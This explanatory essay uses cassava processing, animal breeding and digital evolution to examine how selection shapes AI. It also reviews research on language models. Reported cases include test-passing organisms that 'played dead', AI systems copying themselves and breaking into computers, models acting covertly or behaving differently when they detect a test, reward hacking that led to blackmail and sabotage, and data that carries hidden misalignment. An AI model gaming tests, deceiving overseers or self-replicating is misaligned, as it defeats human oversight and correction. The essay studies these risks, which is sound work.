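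Hundreds of millions of people eat cassava roots. Bitter varieties contain linamarin, which releases cyanide when an enzyme in the plant breaks it down. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Grating brings the enzyme into contact with the linamarin, and much of the cyanide then washes out or escapes into the air. The women could follow every step correctly without knowing any of this chemistry.

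Henrich asks what would happen if one of them tried to save time. She might find that boiling alone removed the bitter taste and prevented immediate stomach trouble, and reasonably decide that the other steps were unnecessary. Her family would seem healthy, but the effects of small amounts of cyanide would build up over years, and when someone fell ill she would have little reason to blame a change she had made long before. In this case, following tradition without question is safer than experimenting and trusting the results.

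Henrich's story is hypothetical, and nobody recorded how the Tukanoans arrived at their method. But there is good evidence that skipping steps causes harm. After the Portuguese brought cassava to Africa, it spread to many places where people had no long experience of processing it. Eating badly processed bitter cassava for several weeks, on a diet short of protein, can cause konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently cripples the legs. During a 1981 drought in northern Mozambique, more than 1,100 people developed it. The drought left them little else to eat, and hungry families could not wait for the roots to dry properly. Dry weather also makes cassava more poisonous, and a poor diet leaves the body less able to dispose of cyanide.

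Konzo can occur without a famine. *Shortcuts in Cassava Processing and Risk of Dietary Cyanide Exposure in Zaire* (Banea, Poulter and Rosling, 1992) describes a region where a new road had opened up trade with the capital. Some villagers shortened the soaking from about three days to one or two so that they could sell their cassava sooner. The flour looked normal but contained much more cyanide, and konzo appeared in the area.

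The traditional procedure was safe, but following it didn't teach people which parts they could safely change. Knowledge of the chemistry later produced a better shortcut. Howard Bradbury, a chemist in Australia, worked out that cassava flour still contains some of the enzyme, which breaks down the remaining linamarin when water is added. People wet the flour, spread it in a thin layer and leave it in the sun for about two hours, and the cyanide escapes as gas. When he and Congolese colleagues taught this to women in a village with many cases of konzo, no new cases appeared during the trial.

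### A wheel that improved without a theory

It is hard to know what people in the past understood about their own customs, so Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) created a small tradition in a laboratory. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, they gave students a wheel with a weight on each of its four spokes. The students could slide the weights in or out to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. There were 14 chains of five students.

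Two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights close to the centre make it easier to turn, and an off-centre balance can help it start. Between the first and fifth students in a chain, the average speed rose from about 124 to about 146 metres an hour, close to the best anyone achieved. Derex and colleagues also showed the students pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster. The last students in the chains did no better at this than the first, so they had inherited good wheels without understanding any better why the wheels worked well.

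In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next. This did not make the wheels faster. The theories were usually incomplete, often covering just one of the two effects. Students who received a theory about one effect tended to explore only that effect, and they learned more about it and less about the other.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the design of their bows and found that they understood some of the mechanics but not all, so we shouldn't conclude that traditions generally work without understanding. Derex and colleagues' task also made selection very easy. The students knew their goal, got a number after every attempt, and lost only a few seconds if the wheel was slow. People who eat cassava have none of these advantages when the harm takes years to appear.

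### Digital organisms that passed the test

Foxes, dogs and wheels can do little to defeat the scoring, but evolving computer programs sometimes manage it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, 2020) gives examples in its collection of researchers' accounts of experiments that went in unexpected directions.

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space in a computer's memory. Copying sometimes introduces errors, which act as mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Ofria wanted to see how a population would evolve if mutations couldn't speed up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, he moved the new program to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than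 its parent, he deleted it.

This seemed to work at first, but then the programs in the main population started copying themselves faster and faster. Ofria found that the test environment gave programs different inputs from the main one. Lehman and colleagues describe the programs as having evolved to "play dead" in the test. Some mutants happened to respond to the test inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed, returned to the main environment and copied themselves rapidly.

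Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs resembled those in the main environment. Programs soon appeared that used the random variation in their inputs to run fast only some of the time. A program that runs fast on half of its runs has an even chance of passing one test, and if it passes, it still has an advantage afterwards. It would pass ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 times. But a program that runs fast on one run in ten would pass all ten 35% of the time, so more testing favours programs that run fast less often. Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the main population and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

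This is one researcher's account of a system he built, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show that they can happen without any intention to deceive. The programs were short lists of instructions with no awareness of being tested. Ofria deleted the variants that were fast in the test, which left a population that was slow in the test. His only reason to expect it to be slow elsewhere was that, until then, speed in the test had matched speed elsewhere.

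### When blind selection makes things safer

The more improvements selection has to make, the more often it needs feedback. Trut's team could score a fox within eight months of its birth and breed a new generation every year, but still took decades to make most of the foxes friendly. A chain of students had 25 attempts at the wheel in total. If a village waited ten years after each change to its cassava recipe to see who fell ill, 25 attempts would take 250 years.

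The harm also has to be visible to whoever or whatever does the selecting. Breeders can easily notice that a fox bites, but they can't tell by looking that a dog carries one copy of a dangerous variant. People can partly detect cyanide by its bitterness, but this may be worse than not tasting it at all if they remove the taste and then think the food is safe. The digital organisms are the extreme case, because the harm disappeared only where Ofria looked for it.

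Selection works by trial and error, so the errors have to be recoverable. Belyaev's staff wore thick gloves, so they could tolerate bites from the foxes. Most traditions developed in many separate communities, so a bad change in one did not destroy the knowledge in the others. Suppose each change to a recipe has a 1% chance of wiping out the village that tries it. If 100 villages each try one change, about one village is lost and the rest can learn from it. If all the villages instead adopt every change together, and make 100 changes in a row with the same 1% risk each time, there is only a 37% chance that any village survives.

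Finally, conditions must stay fairly stable, or change slowly enough for selection to keep up. By the breeder's equation, the foxes could improve by no more than about 0.6 standard deviations a year. If provocation from their surroundings increased faster than that, they would bite more often each year however strictly Trut's team selected them. Customs can change faster than genes, but people still have to know that a change is needed. A family in Mozambique that had always prepared its cassava safely could not tell from the recipe that a drought called for more care. Bradbury's group later developed a paper strip that changes colour with the amount of cyanide in a sample of flour, so people can now check the flour before anyone eats it.

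## Whether lessons from breeding and evolution carry over to AI

On a fox farm, a breeder decides which animals reproduce. It is less clear who selects AI models. Developers choose which versions to release, but customers, rivals and governments influence the choice, and users then copy some models and abandon others. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this amounts to natural selection and will tend to make AI systems selfish.

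### Selection by competition

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants must resemble their parents. When all three conditions hold, natural selection occurs, whatever the individuals are made of. AI models seem to meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

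Competition can make unsupervised AI agents more common even if nobody sets out to breed them. For example, one firm might let its AI purchasing agent sign contracts by itself, while a rival has a manager approve each one. If the first firm is faster and cheaper, it takes the rival's customers until the rival drops the approvals or closes. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, much as evolution has usually favoured selfishness in animals.

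The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding also meets them. Dogs differ, breeders let only some of them reproduce, and pups take after their parents, but many breeds are meek and obedient. Predicting what selection will produce therefore requires knowing who or what does the selecting.

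To make this more precise they use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population in an imaginary "Darwinian space", with an axis for each feature that can make it more or less Darwinian. Most wild animals are near one corner. Empires, which grow and shrink but don't have offspring, are further away, and so are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich think AI differs from the clearest cases on several axes:

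| Feature | Clearest cases of Darwinian evolution | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and sexual reproduction | At least partly engineers' deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Selection | Unguided | By developers, customers and regulators |

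On one view, the most important factor is how much people guide selection. People with some foresight can choose docile AI systems and discard the others. The more they direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that unguided evolution tends to produce.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models have so far qualified more fully. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and outcompeting other models. Boudry and Friederich don't assume that domesticated AI is safe. An army could select AI weapons for lethality, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control.

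Godfrey-Smith's space describes populations well, but a population far from the Darwinian corner can still be dangerous. Inheritance from many sources moves AI away from that corner. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, which is partly how antibiotic resistance spreads. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it survive. Boudry and Friederich's argument holds only if the people who select AI systems want harmless ones and can recognise them.

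Boudry and Friederich offer aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition can reward safety. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But when an airline's planes crash, its own customers die. If an AI agent harms people who are not its owner's customers, the customers have less reason to prefer a safer agent. Boudry and Friederich themselves note two other differences. Regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood ways a reactor might fail, whereas AI could do harm in a great many ways. Engineers also understand how reactors and aircraft work.

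### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

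In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reviews examples from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. One is Tierra, a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some evolve into parasites on the others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards this kind of evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests it on programming problems. As the programs get better at coding, they also get better at improving themselves. Boudry objects that researchers chose the problems and that none of the programs reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this is still breeding, although the breeders no longer decide what each new version contains.

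The three also object to the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select for milk, fur colour or plant size, which have little to do with whether farmers can stay in control. A bull is stronger than a farmer, but the farmer can build a gate that the bull can't work out how to open. AI developers select for cognitive ability and so risk "closing the very gap that enables human control", in words that Boudry quotes.

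Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance must come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are a weak test, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get round an off switch, whereas skill at writing software might. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had programmed them to want power and they had no such evolutionary history.

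Boudry's argument is mostly about whether an AI system would try to defeat its overseers, and his opponents' is about whether it could. The system would be safe if it never tried or if it couldn't succeed. As developers select for greater ability, they lose the protection of the system being unable to succeed and depend more on it not trying.

People need more than superior intelligence to stay in control, though. Bacteria have no intelligence, but resistant strains kill many people because nobody controls how bacteria reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry themselves think that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it matched human abilities. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with only the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, particularly if they cooperated as ants do. Controlling how AI reproduces may therefore matter more than being more intelligent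 than it.

That control is already dispersed, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published the weights. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce the same dangerous type everywhere. But they are more likely to produce a dangerous type somewhere. If 500 groups each had an independent 1% chance of creating an AI system that spread by itself, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that he and his co-authors want absolute and complete centralised human control over AI reproduction. It is hard to see how anyone could achieve this for weights that people have already downloaded.

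### Judging by behaviour alone

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in PNAS in 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will inevitably evaluate complex AI systems in a "phenotypic" way. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Overseers would see only what an AI system does, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures.

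Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, but replies that all breeding was like this until recently. He and Friederich do acknowledge the risk, mentioning potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. In a related case, American breeders crossed in a wild potato, selected the offspring for how well they fried, and in 1967 released a variety called Lenape, which made excellent crisps. Some people who ate it felt sick, and chemists found unusually high levels of glycoalkaloids, poisons that potatoes make naturally. The breeders withdrew Lenape in 1970, and potato breeders now routinely measure these poisons in new varieties. To do this they have to know what to measure, but not which genes are responsible.

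As Boudry says, breeders worked from phenotypes, and this precedent shows that people can often manage without knowing the mechanism. But his opponents are right that phenotypes reveal little about rare failures, and the rule of three shows why. Whether people could manage the same way with AI depends on why not knowing the mechanism was tolerable with dogs and potatoes.

Dog breeders could learn from failures partly because each one was small. Suppose a certain rare situation makes 1% of dogs attack their owners. Whenever it occurs, a few dogs attack, and breeders learn to avoid those lines. Now suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of containing a similar fault. Its copies are identical, so either all of them fail in that situation or none do. The expected number of failures is the same, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that every copy fails at once, with no earlier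 cases to learn from. Identical copies also have an advantage, since testing one tests them all. Once someone finds a fault, a developer can also replace all of its running copies overnight, which no dog breeder can do.

Breeding was also slow. Trut's team needed a year for each generation of foxes, while a developer may train a new model every few months and so has more chances to correct mistakes. But Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports, partly because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves instead of waiting for useful mutations. The danger depends on how quickly harm appears compared with how quickly models change. If a developer releases a model every three months, each trained partly on the output of the last, a fault that takes two years to become visible may have passed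 to eight more models before anyone notices it.

The comparison with breeding is weakest on recovering from mistakes. Owners can put down a dangerous dog, and farmers could stop planting Lenape. A developer can shut down a model on its own computers but not on other people's. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves. The researchers agree that this copying did not result from evolution, but think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Attempts to remove such systems might make the problem worse, because the survivors would be those best at evading removal, as with bacteria and antibiotics.

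Boudry also thinks self-copying AI will probably escape one day and be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. They occasionally do. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a skin fungus had probably wiped out about 90 amphibian species in half a century. A host species can also survive but suffer enormous losses. The myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, and milder strains took over only later.

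Deception would make phenotypic evaluation even less reliable. Müller and colleagues think that deception gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because nothing about a model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, models have learned from human writing how deceptive characters behave. He also points out that companies retrain models that deceive, which selects against deception. But retraining selects only against deception that the companies detect.

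Boudry and Friederich add that a model would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They may be right about motives, but an overseer has much the same problem if a model passes a test for any other misleading reason, as Ofria's digital organisms did. But those organisms reproduced in the main population without Ofria's permission, so they are better evidence about breeders who control only part of reproduction than about full domestication.

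Because so much is unsettled, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks such precaution often does harm. He cites Denmark and other countries that suspended AstraZeneca's covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although covid itself caused far more of them. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify a stricter standard, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

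Such a ban requires some way of recognising a system that can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would check five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist;
- how those changes arise;
- what selects among them;
- what the system can reach, such as the internet, cloud computers or robots.

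An inspector could establish much of this without understanding how the model works. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but they mostly propose prohibitions and safeguards, such as barring the AI from acquiring cloud computers itself. It is still unclear how much ability to evolve would be too much.

### Drives that fit only familiar conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution for a different argument, about what happens when developers train a single model. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants, but few people aim to have as many descendants as possible. They feel hunger, lust and affection for children, and in the distant past, people who acted on these feelings tended to leave descendants. Contraception now lets people satisfy lust without having children. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the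 early 1960s to a little over two, and in more than half of all countries it is too low to keep the population stable without immigration.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce a similar mismatch. Training reinforces whatever leads to rewarded behaviour in the training conditions. That may include drives that would lead to very different behaviour once the AI has options it never had in training. The maze-runner that sought green arrows instead of exits would be a simple case.

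The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in two 2023 essays that evolution is a poor model of training. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain that learns from experience. Genes do not directly specify what a person will value. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so evolution can shape most of those connections only indirectly. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights directly and repeatedly.

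Pope also regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data, and rejects the idea that evolution "trained" people in the past and then "deployed" them in the modern world. A woman who uses contraception today learned what she wants in a world that already had it, not among hunter-gatherers 50,000 years ago. If Pope is right, the differences between ancient and modern people don't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

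His objections make it hard to use human evolution to estimate how often training will go wrong, but they don't show that it won't. More direct evidence shows that it can. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Developers therefore have a remedy that evolution lacked, but it helps only if they think of the relevant change or include it by chance.

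### When selection favours helping people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when natural selection would make machines behave this way.

The individuals in the model are copies of AI systems, each using the same amount of computing power. Copies that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. In each generation (one round of training and use), a copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or spends some of them on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. If the service only made humanity richer, every lineage would share the benefit, and those that contributed nothing would grow fastest. Selection therefore favours helping only if humans give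 something extra to the copies that help.

Humans might restore copies of an AI after a failure that strikes its whole lineage at once, such as a fault in its weights or a power shortage. If they are more likely to restore helpful copies, helping works like insurance. Suppose such a shock comes in one generation in 20, copies otherwise double in number each generation, helping reduces a copy's growth factor by 10%, and humans restore every helpful copy and no others. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock. One that always helps grows 1.8-fold in a normal generation and keeps its size in a shock. One in which half the copies help grows 1.9-fold in a normal generation and halves in a shock. Over 100 generations with five shocks, faster growth multiplies the half-helpful lineage's size relative to the fully helpful one by about 170, but the shocks divide it by 32, so the half-helpful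 lineage ends up about five times as large.

In general, the share of helpful behaviour that gives the fastest long-run growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

where *p* is the chance of a shock and *c* is the cost of helping. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they aim their help. The lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it, is *a*. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helping at all. With the shock rate and cost used above, the favoured share is:

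| Accuracy of human help (*s*) | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself a quarter as well as humans | Half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% | 0 |
| 75% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours not helping if humans are less than about 74% accurate, even if the AI cannot restore itself. It also favours not helping if the AI can restore itself more than about 53% as well as humans can, however accurate the humans are.

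Selection may also remove the conditions that made helping worthwhile. If AI lineages can protect themselves with fewer resources by investing in their own repairs than by earning human help, those that stop helping altogether will grow fastest. A growing AI population may also leave too little human help for each AI. People who distinguish helpful AI from unhelpful AI do the work themselves, while everyone may share the benefit, so such people may become rarer.

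Even if some helping persists, it may not be enough for humanity to survive. In one simulation, the AI population suffered five shocks in the first human generation, and humans flourished. Another simulation began identically but had only one shock. Its AI population grew faster and began to do serious harm before selection had made it helpful enough, and humans declined towards extinction. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 such simulations.

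Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They also assume that copies in a lineage choose independently. If all the copies made the same choice in each generation, mixing helping with not helping would not reduce the lineage's risk, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. The AI systems in the model do not plan, and a simple formula represents all their effects on the size of the human population. "Aligned" means only that a copy provides a service, and a system that did so half the time could still be very dangerous.

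Lo and Zhao use a separate, simpler model of direct human control, which leaves out the shocks. Suppose that overseers restrict the copying of any AI system they judge to be unhelpful, but misjudge one in ten. Genuinely helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking help by 15%, and escaping the overseers' control by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems then grow fastest only if the restriction cuts a system's growth by between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore human wishes grow fastest. Above it, the fakers do, because helpful systems are sometimes restricted by mistake while fakers never are.

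By the same formulas, halving the overseers' error rate to 5% would remove the upper limit, and any penalty above about 11% would favour genuine help. Better behavioural tests might reduce the errors, and so might some knowledge of the mechanism, if overseers could use it to tell a helpful system from one that only looks helpful.

The effects of control may also fade after it ends, but slowly enough that an overseer who judged only by behaviour might see little wrong for 25 years. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of AI behaviour was still aligned on average during the first 25 years without controls (one human generation), although selection would eventually reduce the share to between 20% and 48%.

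## Training experiments on language models

Evidence about foxes and simulated AI lineages applies to language models only by analogy. Researchers can experiment on the models themselves by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing what the copies do. Before 2025, such experiments showed that a model can keep a harmful habit planted by researchers, even after safety training. More recent experiments test whether training for good behaviour reduces harm in situations that the training didn't cover.

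### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly. They defined covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the people in charge, for example by hiding that a rule had been broken or doing badly in a test on purpose. They wrote a short list of principles against this and trained the models to reason about the principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the trained models acted covertly much less often, but some serious failures remained.

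These models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. After the training, they wrote more often that the situation might be a test. They might therefore have learned to avoid covert actions in general, or only when they suspected that someone was checking. To separate these possibilities, the researchers edited the chain of thought, changing only the model's stated view of its situation, and let the model continue from there. The models acted covertly less often when the text treated the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't.

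Awareness of a test therefore affects what these models do. The experiment can't measure how much of the improvement came from awareness, because a model might suspect a test without writing that it does. The researchers concluded only that awareness might explain part of it. Their method also needs reasoning that people can read, and they warned that models' reasoning was drifting away from ordinary English.

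Training can also change deception in a way that an overseer who only counts lies would miss. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave models a reason to lie without telling them to. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) made some open models lie less often when the examples favoured honesty. Fine-tuning on examples graded for deception made lies succeed more often but did not clearly change how often the models lied. The experiment covered only a few models and conversations.

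### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute measures how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and whether it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The first measure misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and the second may not reflect what the model notices without being asked. The Institute adds that some awareness may be unavoidable. If developers don't yet give models high-stakes jobs, a model with that information can reasonably infer that any such job is a test.

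Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness of being tested in the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activity lay towards its "evaluator" end. They compared questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with messages from real chats. At each model's best layer, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

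GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. The internal score was only weakly correlated with whether an answer contained such a sign. The correlation was always below 0.19, and a random direction correlated more strongly in four of the six models. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four models towards the "evaluator" end while they wrote, the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

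It is unclear which measure, if either, captures what an overseer cares about. The internal score may partly reflect style, since chat messages are written differently from benchmark questions. But the steering experiment suggests that the score is related to what models write about tests, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. Training may also increase this awareness. In the larger of two Olmo models, the share of answers with some sign of it rose from 0.9% before the developer's fine-tuning to 6.1% after all the fine-tuning was complete.

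A model may behave differently in tests for an innocent reason, such as having learned the usual format of test questions too well, or because it pursues other aims when it thinks nobody is checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that test results alone can't distinguish the two. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

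### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can make a model worse in ways that nobody looked for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though no training example had mentioned such things. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

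The effect is real but uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) note that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, so that any difference would come from the flaws and not from learning to program. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentences three times. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

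Schreiber and Goldstein ran each comparison twice with different random seeds. Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned both times. The other seven never did, and three became more misaligned only once, so their results depended on the seed even though the training data was the same.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment yet. Across the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping before it appeared kept 93% of the skill on average, though only 75% in the worst case. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training too long.

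That may be too optimistic. A developer knows when to stop training only if she is testing for the harm, and before 2025 hardly anyone would have asked a programming model about betrayal. "Safe" here means that 720 short completions showed no significant difference, a test that could have missed a rare but serious fault. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data instead of code, stopping early avoided a related problem, a general loss of truthfulness, in only 67% of cases.

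Other training data can have larger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. The researchers extracted a direction for honesty from the original model's internal activity and added it to the fine-tuned model. This lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%, so knowing one internal feature helped reduce the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

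A developer also cannot always avoid the problem by inspecting the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but other models could still become misaligned by training on the remaining sequences, which would have looked harmless to a person reading them.

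Researchers have made some progress in predicting which behaviour will get worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might use this to spot problems in advance, but only on questions that somebody has thought to test.

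### Telling a model that it may cheat

In the experiments on insecure code, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. A developer can produce a similar effect by accident if training teaches the model reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks, then went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the broader misconduct.

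In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and changed the automatic tests to require wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the required answers. The instructions hinted at both tricks. Training rewarded the model whenever it passed, and the models that learned to cheat eventually cheated nearly every time.

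Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor its thoughts. In another, it could frame a human trader to get its own trading programme expanded. They combined these results and eight ratings from simulated conversations into one score, where higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat without special instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Models given instructions that allowed cheating scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

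Two papers from 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer partial explanations of why permission to cheat should prevent blackmail. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that if an instruction already makes the model behave in the unwanted way, training has less to change, and the model may learn to behave that way only when something like the instruction is present. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that provoked more of the unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Developers can use this as a rule of thumb to compare many candidate instructions before training, with little compute and without knowing which internal processes change.

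Without that knowledge, it is hard to predict when the remedy will fail. Jose and Stastny note that the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the reward hacking experiment with other models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues report that inoculated models still gave rare misaligned answers, and that some contexts might bring out more.

A second remedy failed in a more worrying way. Jose and Stastny wanted protection that would last through later training, including training the developer didn't control. Before the programming tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model seemed to believe this. It said so when asked, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it scored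 between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every cheating model not trained on the documents.

Jose and Stastny suspect that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, and that the original training had already linked cheating with bad character. To test whether documents can create a new association, they wrote others linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Models that read these and then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they say they can't tell which difference between the two cases matters. Their result is still a reason not to approve a model because it passed a thorough interview about its beliefs, if it will be trained again.

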